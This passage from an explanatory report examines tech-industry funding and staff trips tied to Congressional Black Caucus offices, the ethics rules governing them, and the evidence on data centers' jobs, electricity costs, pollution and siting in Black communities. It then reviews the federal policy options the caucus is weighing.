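Some of these trips involved caucus members' offices. The Austin group included the legislative director for Representative Valerie Foushee, a caucus member who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI task force. Center Forward invited aides from the offices of two other caucus members, Jennifer McClellan of Virginia and Marc Veasey of Texas, according to Shaw (2026), in *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs*. Center Forward explained that McClellan's legislative director could discuss building enough grid capacity for AI. It doesn't disclose its donors, but Salesforce disclosed giving it $55,000 in 2025 and $70,000 in the first five months of 2026.

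The Center Forward program included a stop at Helion Energy, a fusion startup that has agreed to supply power for Microsoft's AI data centers. The discussion there covered federal funding, permits and the grid, which are close to the subjects the caucus has to consider, although Center Forward organized its trips for a wider group of House aides.

Sponsors have to explain why they invited each person, and their answers are often candid. In a 2025 filing with the Clerk of the House, a sponsor wrote that it had invited Representative Scott Peters's chief of staff because Peters sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and that it expected her to offer insights into how AI was shaping conversations about public safety. Choosing guests this way suits both a serious policy discussion and a lobbyist who wants to reach the people working on a bill.

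The Innovative Future Collective had the closest ties to lobbyists. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of the 15 people on the group's advisory committee were current or recent corporate lobbyists, including at least six for AI companies. A political fundraising firm that works for Senate Democrats created the group in December 2024. Its guests in London stayed at a five-star hotel.

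MIT also paid for travel and hotels, according to an invitation filed with the Clerk of the House, and restricted its seminar to senior aides working on AI policy. Its faculty gave the talks, and the program included time for questions and a tour of two laboratories. Paid travel is therefore a common way to teach congressional staff about AI, and we can learn more from the sponsor's interests and choice of speakers than from the free hotel room.

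The Progressive Policy Institute's data center tour was unusual because caucus members sent their aides while the caucus was trying to agree on a position, though the tour looks modest compared with a stay in London.

### Raising money for a charity

Federal law generally forbids members of Congress to ask for anything of value from people whose interests their official duties could substantially affect. But it lets the House Ethics Committee make exceptions, and the committee has made a broad one for charities. Under the House Ethics Manual, members may generally ask a company to give to a 501(c)(3) charity if they use no official resources, don't suggest that the House endorses the request and don't benefit personally.

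A lawmaker can therefore ask Amazon for a gift to the foundation, but not for a personal gift. The general permission for charities doesn't cover the institute, which is a 501(c)(4), so members need the committee's written approval before raising money for it. Trading a vote for a gift would be bribery even if all the money went to scholarships. The LD-203 reports list the donor and recipient but not who asked for the gift, so they can't show whether lawmakers on either board raised any of the money.

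House members may serve on a nonprofit's board if they aren't paid for it, even alongside executives whose companies lobby them. The advisory council is also allowed, because it advises the foundation. The ban on private support for congressional operations would be relevant if, for instance, the foundation lent its staff to write the caucus's data center policy.

The conferences raise even fewer legal problems. Members may accept free admission to a large event connected with their official duties if the organizer invites them and expects at least 25 people from outside Congress. The foundation's conference attracts thousands. A speech by a Meta executive isn't a gift to the lawmakers in the audience, no matter who paid for the slot.

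### Accepting a paid trip

The rules on privately paid travel are stricter. The sponsor must give each guest a completed form with an hour-by-hour agenda, which the guest forwards to the Ethics Committee at least 30 days before the trip, according to the Clerk of the House's *Primary Trip Sponsor Form*. An aide's boss must also certify to the Clerk of the House that the trip relates to the aide's official duties and won't create the appearance of using public office for private gain.

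After the trip, the sponsor has 10 days to complete a second form, and the traveler has 15 days to file the paperwork with the Clerk of the House, who makes it public. Approval sometimes comes very late. In a letter dated September 23, 2025, and filed with the Clerk, the Ethics Committee approved an Energy and Commerce Committee aide's trip to Keswick, Virginia, with Center Forward. The trip began the next day. The letter doesn't explain the delay. The committee may still have reviewed the trip carefully, but a late decision leaves little time to change the program if the committee objects to part of it.

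The rules are tighter for a sponsor that employs or hires a lobbyist. It may pay only for attendance at a one-day event, and the lobbyist may have no more than a minimal role in planning the trip. The sponsor may provide one night's lodging, or two if it explains why the second is necessary, according to the form filed with the Clerk of the House.

These limits apply to sponsors that have their own lobbyists. A nonprofit without any can offer a longer trip, even if companies that lobby Congress fund it or lobbyists sit on its advisory committee. This helps to explain why nonprofits, rather than companies, sponsor so many of these trips. Politico's *Lobbyists exploit massive loophole to wine and dine lawmakers aides* (2024), an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, examines lobbyists' role in staff retreats paid for by nonprofits.

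Kelle Strickland, who runs one such nonprofit, the Congressional Institute, defended the lobbyists' role, saying many had worked in Congress and understood what members and staff needed. Strickland was previously counsel to the chair of the House Ethics Committee, which approves the trips. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2023) has questioned how well the committee enforces the rule and asked it to disclose whether a number of members' travel requests had complied.

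The same requirements apply when the Congressional Black Caucus Institute pays for lawmakers to travel to its conference in Mississippi, and they apply to the data center tour if the Progressive Policy Institute paid the aides' travel costs. A one-day visit could meet the stricter limits even if the think tank employed a lobbyist, as long as the lobbyist played almost no part in planning it. The think tank's funding from Google, Meta and Amazon would not by itself make the trip improper under the rules.

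## What data centers bring to Black communities

A data center brings construction work, some permanent jobs and often a lot of tax revenue. It also uses enormous amounts of electricity and, depending on its design and power source, can strain the water supply, make noise and pollute the air. A county may collect the property taxes while households in several states pay more for power. The same project can therefore help some of a caucus member's constituents and harm others.

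### Jobs and taxes

The most useful jobs estimate comes from *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings summary of research by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright. They linked about 1,500 data centers to county employment and wage records from 2003 to 2024. Companies tend to build in places that are already growing, so comparing counties with and without data centers would exaggerate the benefits. They instead compared places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. This comparison is fairer, but it is less precise because they found only 52 canceled projects.

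In the decade after a place got its first large data center, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. These industries start out small in a typical county, so the increases amount to only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change. Home prices rose by 2% to 5%, which helps homeowners but not renters, and Black households are less likely than white ones to own their homes.

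Bahar and Wright's estimates became less favorable after they enlarged their sample. An earlier summary in Site Selection, apparently of the same work, put the increase in total private employment at 4% to 5% and the increase in wages at 3% to 4%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, but the revision went against the industry's interests, so there is little reason to think the donations made the results more favorable.

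*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also found lasting gains in employment and in the number of businesses. The effect on construction was strongest in the early years. Building a very large campus can employ thousands of people, but most of them leave when it is finished. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* argues that promised job totals often include these temporary positions, and that electricians and other well-paid workers often travel from project to project. A huge construction site can therefore employ few local residents.

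Tax revenue is probably the stronger local argument. According to Brookings, a single hyperscale campus, the kind companies like Google and Meta build for their own use, can become one of a county's largest taxpayers. But states often give up revenue to attract these projects. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025.

### Electricity, water and noise

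If a data center pays the full cost of the new power plants and lines it needs, and helps pay for the existing grid, other customers' bills can fall. If it pays too little, other customers make up the difference. A data center can also raise prices by competing for a limited supply of power.

Higher costs are clearest in PJM, the grid that serves 65 million people in 13 states. Its power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and Brookings attributes nearly two thirds of the increase to data centers. That is about $8 billion, or roughly $125 per person served, though businesses pay part of it. Many Black households share the cost even if they don't live near a data center, because the region includes Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington.

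*Is AI Trained on Public Money?* (Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher, 2025) found that growth in data centers' energy use had no detectable effect on local retail electricity prices between 2010 and 2023. But its data end before most of the AI boom, and its model suggested that larger increases in demand could raise prices. Alvarez and colleagues did find higher electricity prices, which emerged later than the gains in jobs. These results are compatible if the grid could absorb the industry's earlier growth but is struggling with its current growth.

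Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, reported the widely repeated figure that electricity costs had risen by as much as 267% since 2020 for people living near data centers. That is the top of a range, so it is a poor guide to a typical household's bill. Nationally, residential electricity rates rose by about 32% between July 2020 and July 2025, for many reasons besides data centers.

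Jennifer McClellan, a caucus member from Virginia, has argued that the companies creating the new demand should pay for it (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026, *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*).

Alvarez and colleagues also found that counties with growing data centers drew more water from public supplies, and that the increase lasted. Residents near data centers in some rural communities told Capital B that their tap water had turned brown or stopped running. Their accounts are a good reason to test the water, but they don't establish the cause.

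Capital B reported that developers are planning at least 20 data centers in the predominantly Black cities of southern Fulton County, Georgia. One resident, who lives about six miles from a proposed facility with 1.9 million square feet of floor space, objected to the noise, the use of water and electricity, and the loss of trees. She probably won't hear the facility at that distance, but it could still affect her power costs.

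### Where companies build

The odds of hosting a data center are 2.2 times as high in majority-Black neighborhoods as in white neighborhoods in the same state, according to the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026). Researchers at George Washington University and American University published the study on November 19. They combined the locations of 5,291 data centers with data on 81,000 census tracts, small areas that approximate neighborhoods. *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) reported that the odds were 2.6 times as high in majority-Hispanic neighborhoods and 4.2 times as high in majority-Asian ones.

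"Twice as likely" is a fair translation because few tracts have a data center, which makes the ratio of odds close to the ratio of probabilities. For example, if 5% of comparable white tracts had one, about 10% of majority-Black tracts would.

The gap remained after the researchers accounted for population, household income, education, land costs and distance from major transmission lines, so cheaper land and nearby power lines don't fully explain it. It could still reflect things they didn't measure. Dhanaraj Thakur, one of the researchers, told Gault he doubted that developers were deliberately choosing communities of color. The researchers partly blame redlining, the historical practice of denying loans to Black Americans and others in ways that kept them in particular neighborhoods. Utilities often ran transmission lines through those neighborhoods, and the lines now attract data centers.

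The overall odds combine small and large data centers, although the study notes how much the types differ. Many of the facilities are colocation centers, where a landlord rents space to other companies, often in or near a city. The largest hyperscale campuses mostly go to white rural areas. A map of current residents and facilities also doesn't show which came first. In Augusta, Georgia, officials authorized a $2 billion data center in 2022, and two thirds of the people who have since moved into a nearby housing development are Black, according to *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026), a Capital B article republished by ABC News.

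In May, *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that companies do not systematically place data centers in poorer or less white neighborhoods. The study covered 5,105 data center campuses, including announced ones due to open by 2030. On average, the host neighborhoods had higher incomes than other neighborhoods.

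The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues compared simple averages for each opening year, without adjusting for land costs or transmission lines. They also found that data centers opening from 2010 to 2027 were in neighborhoods with a lower white share on average, although the difference was often not statistically significant in a given year. The pattern reverses for 2028 to 2030 because companies plan to build in whiter and more rural places. The study treated all nonwhite residents as one group, so its results can't show the pattern for Black neighborhoods separately.

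Together, the studies suggest that Black neighborhoods have more than their share of existing data centers, but white rural areas will get many of the giant new ones. A policy that covers only new hyperscale campuses could therefore miss many of the facilities behind the "twice as likely" finding.

### Hearings and nondisclosure agreements

Residents can't bargain over a project they don't know about. Alongside the siting study, Capital B published figures on hearings from a separate source, a Harvard tool called Zoned Out. According to ABC News, communities that got a hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, while those that didn't were roughly 60% people of color. The 60% figure includes Hispanic, Asian and other residents as well as Black residents.

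Officials or residents blocked 66% of the projects that had a hearing, while 80% of those without one went ahead. Hearings may be more common where residents have already organized against a project, and organized residents are more likely to win, so holding a hearing for every data center wouldn't necessarily stop two thirds of them.

Local zoning law also affects whether residents get a hearing. The National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet 3* (2025) explains that under "by right" zoning, a developer that meets the written requirements can build without a public hearing or a discretionary decision by officials. By-right rules that communities adopted for warehouses years ago may now allow data centers too. At the federal level, the Environmental Protection Agency plans to stop requiring states to notify the public and take comments before they approve air pollution permits, Capital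 B reported.

Nondisclosure agreements can keep even elected officials from discussing a proposal. The council in Marion County, South Carolina, a majority-Black rural county, signed one before voting on a data center. The vote took place in January while residents were preparing for a winter storm, according to Capital B. The county had announced the meeting, but the agenda listed the data center as "Project Liberty", with no details.

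Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a rich company is buying, and rivals could learn where it plans to expand. These reasons justify confidentiality while the company is choosing a site, but they become much weaker once officials are about to vote on zoning or tax breaks.

On September 29, three days before Shaw's article appeared, Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland sent letters to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle about their nondisclosure agreements with government officials. Raskin is the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that described the letters as partly an attempt to appeal to voters' anger about AI before the midterms. Three of the four companies are among the donors Shaw counted. The minority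 party generally can't force companies to answer such letters, but Raskin could issue subpoenas if he becomes the committee's chairman in January.

### Bessemer, Alabama

Bessemer is a majority-Black city near Birmingham, in the district of Representative Terri Sewell, who chairs the foundation's board. Developers want to build a $14 billion data center campus there, and the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement about it.

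*Black Communities Across the US Refuse to Be Sacrifice Zones* describes a project matching Bessemer's that would cost nearly $15 billion. The campus would replace 700 acres of forest and use as much electricity as a city the size of Seattle. It would also need nearly 2 million gallons of water a day, about as much as 6,500 typical American households use.

City leaders said the plan would transform the town, bringing jobs and putting it at the center of the technology industry. Their financial case is plausible because even a modest tax on a $14 billion development could matter a great deal to a small city. Their case on jobs is harder to judge because the Brookings estimate of 100 to 200 jobs is for a typical county, and this campus would be far larger than a typical data center. Still, there is no reason to expect permanent jobs to rise in proportion to the investment.

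Officials also changed the zoning to allow industrial facilities on farmland. That could matter more in the long run than the first campus, because it may allow others to be built with little public input.

The city decides the zoning, so Sewell has no vote on it, though she votes on federal bills that could affect the project. Nothing suggests that the companies' gifts to the foundation affected what happened in Bessemer.

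### Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented pollution comes from gas turbines that power the data centers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI's first large data center, Colossus 1, is in Memphis. Most of the evidence concerns a larger set of turbines that powers Colossus 2 from just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. None of the money in Shaw's total came from xAI.

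*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, rose by about half near the Southaven turbines from April to July 2026. The researchers used two satellites to compare nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 kilometers of the turbines with levels farther away, then checked how that difference had changed from the same days and hours in the two previous years. No other place among the 656 urban locations they examined had shown such an unusual increase since 2020.

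The pollution grew as the company added turbines, and it spread downwind. Two nearby power plants could not account for it. About 116,000 people live in the area where the increase was largest. Of them, 76% are Black and about two thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorized the turbines. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor, so the increase might have gone unmeasured without the satellites.

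Qiang and colleagues estimated that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how pollution affects health. These deaths come from fine particles that form in the air as the exhaust travels, so only about half occur within 150 kilometers of the turbines. The estimate leaves out several other harms, including childhood asthma linked to nitrogen dioxide. Black neighborhoods in southern Memphis get much of the local pollution, but the estimated deaths are spread over a far larger area.

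The company uses turbines because connecting a large data center to the grid can take years. Mississippi regulators classified the turbines as temporary mobile equipment, which exempted them from the permits a power plant needs. The company is building a permanent plant at the site with much stricter pollution controls. When sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the turbines' estimated health damage per unit of electricity is about the same as that of the regional grid, which includes coal plants.

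The company could still make the turbines much cleaner by adding equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, which 14 of them already had. This would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, the health benefits are about one and a half times the cost. But if the equipment is added to the existing turbines and only their remaining time in Southaven is counted, the benefits are less than 8% of the cost. A regulator who considers only that period could reasonably reject the equipment, even though the turbines may later pollute somewhere else.

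The NAACP has sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company runs the turbines illegally. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a federal court refused to dismiss the case. Judge Debra Brown also rejected the argument that the turbines count as mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to a CNBC report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether the company broke the law.

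The lawsuit alleges emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Qiang and colleagues estimated about 1,900 metric tons, based on how much the turbines ran. The higher figure may be for turbines running at or near full power all year.

### Richland Parish, Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion project is the companies' strongest example of local benefits. It is in a rural parish in northeastern Louisiana that is majority white but has a large Black population. When Meta announced the project in late 2024, it planned to spend more than $10 billion and create at least 500 permanent jobs. Planned spending has since grown fivefold, to more than $50 billion, while the number of promised permanent jobs has only doubled, to about 1,000. Meta also promises 7,500 construction jobs at the peak.

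Gault reported that local sales tax revenue has already risen by 2,000%, which paid for $50,000 bonuses for area teachers. But revenue from construction may fall sharply when the work ends, so the parish can't count on paying similar bonuses every year.

Louisiana's tax breaks for Meta's Hyperion data center are worth an estimated $3.3 billion, or $3.3 million for each of the 1,000 permanent jobs, according to *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* (Hazelwood, 2026). The estimate predates Meta's latest expansion. The state's economic development agency says that Meta would not have come without the exemption. However, Brookings found that power, land and fiber-optic connections generally determine where hyperscale companies build, and that incentives are small compared with the investment. If this applies to Hyperion, Louisiana might have got the data center without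 the tax breaks.

Entergy, the local utility, plans to build 10 power plants for Hyperion, along with 1.5 gigawatts of solar power and storage and more than 100 miles of transmission lines, according to *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026). At full capacity, the site will provide more than 5 gigawatts of computing power. One gigawatt can power several hundred thousand homes.

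Meta says it pays for the energy and infrastructure it uses, and that its agreements will save Entergy Louisiana's customers $2.65 billion over 20 years, or about $130 million a year. Those savings are possible if Meta's payments cover costs that other customers would otherwise pay. The main risk is that Meta might need less power than it expects, or leave before the new plants are paid off. Customers' bills would then depend on how well the contracts protect them.

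Some Louisiana Democrats now have doubts about the tax exemption, which passed almost unanimously in 2024. Kyle Green, who chairs the House Democratic Caucus in the state legislature, said he would probably have voted differently had he known what it would do. Edmond Jordan, chairman of the Louisiana Legislative Black Caucus, said his vote was not an endorsement of data centers, because the bill began as a measure on fiber-optic cables. But the final version explicitly included data centers (Mckendry, 2026, *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their votes*). Members of Congress may also have to vote before they know how large the projects will become.

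The project has also raised a conflict-of-interest question. Hazelwood found that state senator Jay Morris, a Republican who voted for the tax breaks, bought and sold land around the site with business partners. They sold hundreds of acres to Entergy for a gas power plant. Morris denied wrongdoing, saying the tax breaks applied to all data centers and his landholdings were public record.

### What residents want

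A September 2026 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that 66% of Black respondents opposed an AI data center in their area, 6% supported one, and 28% took neither side. Among all respondents, 65% were opposed.

National polls often interview about 1,000 people, of whom perhaps 120 are Black. A group of that size has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between Black respondents and everyone else could easily be due to chance, but the gap between opposition and support is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The results suggest that Black Americans dislike the idea of a nearby data center about as much as other Americans do, but they don't show how many would accept one in exchange for lower bills or guaranteed local jobs.

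A woman in Clarksdale, Mississippi, told Capital B that she was neither for nor against a proposed data center there, because everything has a downside. She worried about elderly neighbors who couldn't afford to move away from the pollution.

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers on November ballots in 10 states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). But these votes are poor evidence of what Black communities want, because very few Black voters could take part. The places that held them were on average more than 83% white and less than 5% Black, ABC News reported.

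## The policies the caucus is choosing among

CNBC reported on September 20, 2026, that caucus members want to agree on a data center policy before the new Congress begins in January 2027. It cited people who had attended the foundation's conference that month. Shaw relayed the report without naming those people, so it isn't clear whether the timetable came from the caucus's leaders or from others at the conference.

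There was still no sign of an agreement in early December. The caucus's press feed had carried nothing about data centers through November 24, and no report had appeared elsewhere that it had adopted a position.

A joint position wouldn't bind any member's vote, but Democratic leaders would learn from it what the caucus's members are likely to accept. The January deadline makes practical sense because bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the sponsors of every pending data center bill will have to reintroduce it and collect cosponsors again. If the caucus has agreed by then, it can ask for changes before the new versions come out.

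Members could support a halt to construction, make data centers pay for their own electricity, give residents more information and more say, or help companies build faster in exchange for safeguards. Most of these policies are compatible. The main disagreement is over whether companies should keep building while Congress writes the rules.

### A halt to construction

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24. The bill would stop companies from building new data centers or expanding existing ones, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

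The halt applies to data centers that develop or run AI at scale and exceed certain electricity loads, so it would not affect every building full of servers. It would end when Congress had passed laws in three areas, which Mollenkamp sets out in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*:

- The federal government would have to review AI products before their release, to check that they don't threaten people's health, privacy or civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
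- Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI. This includes policies to prevent AI from displacing them and to spread AI companies' wealth.
- New data centers could not raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and communities could reject them.

Even if Congress solved the electricity problem and gave every town a veto, the halt would continue until it had also agreed on how to share the wealth of AI companies. A member who supports the bill only because of local concerns would be voting for a pause that could last years after Congress had addressed those concerns.

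The bill would also have the Commerce Department ban exports of chips and other computing hardware to countries without similar rules. Without this ban, companies could build the same data centers abroad. The ban is presumably why the House sent the bill to its Foreign Affairs Committee as well as to Energy and Commerce. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists the bill as pending there.

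The best argument for a moratorium is that it would give companies a strong reason to help pass the laws that end it. As long as they can build data centers, they lose little if Congress takes years to regulate them, and may even prefer it. A moratorium would also prevent some mistakes that are hard to undo, because power plants and transmission lines last for decades and someone has to keep paying for them. Sanders said it would "give us time" to understand the risks of AI.

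The main objection to halting construction is the cost to places that want data centers. Richland Parish's extra sales tax revenue, for example, comes from construction, and a ban on expansions could keep Meta's project there from growing. A halt also wouldn't clean up the power supply of data centers that are already running or lower the bills they have already raised. By making computing scarcer, it could make existing data centers more valuable and protect Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft from newer competitors.

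Representative André Carson of Indiana, a caucus member and cosponsor, made his case in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). He acknowledged that data centers could create good union jobs but wanted a pause until "common sense protections" were in place. His press release also cites two heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as open to a slowdown. Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei's condition was that other countries slow down too. Their statements are weak support for this bill, because it would halt construction in the United States first and use export controls to put pressure on other countries.

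### Making data centers pay for their power

In September, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on electricity costs from Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida. It would require state utility regulators to consider charging large data centers the full extra cost of any power plants, transmission lines and local wires that a utility builds or upgrades to serve them. The bill covers sites that need at least 100 megawatts, enough power for tens of thousands of homes.

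If a utility spends $500 million on new equipment for one data center and spreads the cost evenly over a million customers, each pays $500 over the years. Under the proposed standard, the data center would pay the full $500 million. It would also have to provide financial guarantees for the cost of the upgrades, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). The guarantees would protect other customers if the company left early or used less power than planned. That possibility is the main risk for Entergy's customers in Louisiana.

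But regulators would only have to *consider* the standard. They would have one year to start and two years to finish, and they could then decide to change nothing. The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, a 1978 law that lists standards for state regulators to consider. Congress has generally left retail electricity rates to the states, so this is a familiar way to encourage them to act without requiring it. Several states, including Ohio, already have special rates for very large customers, so the bill would matter most in states that haven't yet dealt with the issue.

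The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52–0 in July, and the full House passed it 417–3 on September 16. Two weeks later it failed in the Senate, where it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to move forward. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and wanted a law that required data centers to cover their costs. John Thune, the Republican leader, replied that Democrats just wanted to deny Republicans a win before the election.

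Both explanations are probably partly true. Schumer described the bill accurately, since a state could comply with it without changing anyone's utility bill. But almost every House Democrat who voted had supported it that same month, and passing a weak bill wouldn't have stopped Congress from passing a stronger one later. The coming election very likely had something to do with the Senate vote.

This approach appeals to the caucus because it helps far more people than just those who live near a data center. Castor said in her *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half. That increase, of which data centers are only one cause, explains why the bill attracted so many votes. The approach also lets communities keep the construction jobs and tax revenue, at least where companies are willing to pay the full cost.

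The industry objects that the bill singles it out. A steel mill that needs 100 megawatts may require the same new lines as a data center. Committee leaders still narrowed the bill to data centers, and Josh Levi, who runs the trade group Data Center Coalition, complained about the change, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Jennifer McClellan Brings Data Center and Telecom Policy* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports that the group also maintains its members cover the cost of their own power. If they do, the standard should cost them very little.

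Levi's point about fairness is reasonable, but the bill has bigger problems from a household's point of view:

- It covers only the cost of upgrades. A data center could pay for every new wire it needs and still drive up prices by competing for scarce power, as in the PJM region.
- The 100-megawatt threshold leaves out smaller data centers, including many of those in cities.
- The bill deals with power from utilities, and a company can avoid utilities by running its own gas turbines. If a grid connection becomes more expensive, some companies may choose turbines, as xAI did in Southaven to avoid a long wait.

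A policy that lowers electricity bills in one place could add to air pollution in another, which is especially relevant to the caucus. Members who want to make data centers pay could address this by pairing the legislation with stricter rules on turbines.

A mandatory version would fix the bill's most obvious weakness but would not by itself solve any of these three problems. It would also be harder to pass, since some of the 417 supporters probably voted for the bill because it left the decision to the states.

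### Disclosure, local consent and benefit agreements

Some proposals would leave decisions about data centers mostly to local communities but give residents more power over them. They range from publishing basic facts about a project to giving a community the right to refuse it.

Carson has also introduced a bill of this kind, the AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act. According to his office, it would require data centers to be transparent and make neighborhood input "central to any new development". The transparency requirement is relevant to the complaints about nondisclosure agreements in Bessemer and Marion County.

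Another proposal concerns what happens after a data center opens. It appears in the Senate pages of the Congressional Record (2026) for March 25 and would have operators report on each site with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. The reports would cover:

- how much energy and water the site used in each month of the previous year
- where the water came from
- how the site generated any power of its own
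- how much energy and water it expects to use over at least the next five years, and how it proposes to reduce that use

The threshold is a quarter of the one in the House's electricity bill, so it would cover many more of the medium-sized facilities in and around cities. The question about on-site power would also make it much harder for a company to run gas turbines without officials noticing.

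Disclosure is cheap and hard to argue against, as long as companies can keep a location confidential while they negotiate for land. But information doesn't itself lower electricity bills or reduce air pollution, so it helps residents only if they can use it to change a decision.

Local consent would give them that ability. The moratorium bill makes it one condition for ending the halt, but Congress could also consider it separately. Its main weakness is that the community with the veto may not be the one that suffers the harm. A local vote in Southaven, for example, would not have helped the people across the state line in Memphis who breathe much of the turbines' pollution. A town can also reject a project that would have lowered bills across the region by sharing the cost of the grid.

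A veto could also move data centers toward the communities least able to use it, because opponents need time to attend meetings and often need a lawyer. If wealthier towns refuse projects and poorer ones can't afford to, the difference in how many data centers each gets could grow.

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local residents benefits such as local hiring, limits on noise, or money for schools and parks, usually in return for their support. Brookings' February webinar *How Community Benefit Agreements Can Mitigate Public Concerns About Data Centers* (2026) considered them as a response to the backlash. Their advantage over a federal law is that they can be tailored to a particular town's needs. A town with high unemployment can ask for training, and one with a failing water system can ask the company to help repair it.

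However, a small city has little experience negotiating with a company worth trillions of dollars, and it has most of its bargaining power before construction begins. Once the building is finished, an agreement without specific targets and penalties may be worth little. Congress can't negotiate each contract, but it could pay for independent lawyers and engineers to advise communities. That would probably help a place like Marion County more than a general requirement to consult residents.

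### Building faster, with safeguards

Centrist Democrats generally want more data centers on better terms. In *No Free Ride*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Schmidt (2026) argues that communities shouldn't have to choose between refusing economic growth and accepting development "at any cost". Schmidt calls data centers essential to the country's long-term growth but recognizes that they put new demands on the communities that host them.

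The New Democrat Coalition (2026), a group of centrist House Democrats, made a similar argument in a March letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its energy and water subcommittee. The coalition said that smart federal policy could ensure "innovation, economic growth, and community benefits", and named community opposition and the state of the electric grid among the obstacles. Appropriators decide how much money agencies get, so the coalition was seeking federal funding as well as new regulations.

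The other part of this approach is faster permitting. Large energy projects often need years of environmental review, and many Democrats who want more clean power would like to shorten it. The SPEED Act, cosponsored by Republican Bruce Westerman of Arkansas and Democrat Jared Golden of Maine, would overhaul those reviews. Axios's *Future of Energy* described faster permitting as one of the few things members of Congress widely agree on, although members had yet to reach a compromise.

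There is a good argument that faster permitting would help Black communities. Electricity prices rise when demand grows faster than supply, and new plants and lines increase supply. A faster grid connection might also have spared people in southern Memphis some of the pollution from xAI's turbines.

But this argument works much better for transmission lines and clean power than for data centers. Faster approval of a gas plant or a data center can give neighbors less time to find out about it. WE ACT's *Congress urged to reject fast tracking of harmful data centers* describes a letter from opponents who warn that developers are repeating the fossil fuel industry's pattern of targeting low-income communities, Tribal communities and communities of color. KeShaun Pearson, a Memphis campaigner, urged Congress to stop "the continual sacrificing of majority Black families".

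Opponents of fast-tracking also point out in the letter that nearly half of US data centers are already in such communities. But the three categories together cover so much of the country that they might contain nearly half of the data centers even if companies chose sites at random. The Multiracial Democracy Project's siting study is better evidence for the same concern because it had a comparison group.

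The Trump administration also wants faster permitting. Its AI policy framework, released a week before the moratorium bill, called for Congress to streamline permits for data centers, avoid "open-ended" liability for AI companies and limit the states' power to regulate them. A caucus member who supports faster permitting without specific safeguards would therefore differ little from the administration on permits.

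### Where members and civil rights groups stand

Only a few caucus members have taken a public position that is easy to place.

| Member | Position on record |
|---|---|
| Terri Sewell, Alabama | Cosponsors the moratorium bill |
| André Carson, Indiana | Cosponsors the moratorium bill and introduced a transparency bill |
| Bonnie Watson Coleman, New Jersey | Cosponsors the moratorium bill |
| Jennifer McClellan, Virginia | Cosponsors the House electricity bill |
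| Raphael Warnock, Georgia | Voted to take up the House electricity bill in the Senate |
| Hakeem Jeffries, New York | Has called for AI companies to "continue to thrive", with protections against misuse |

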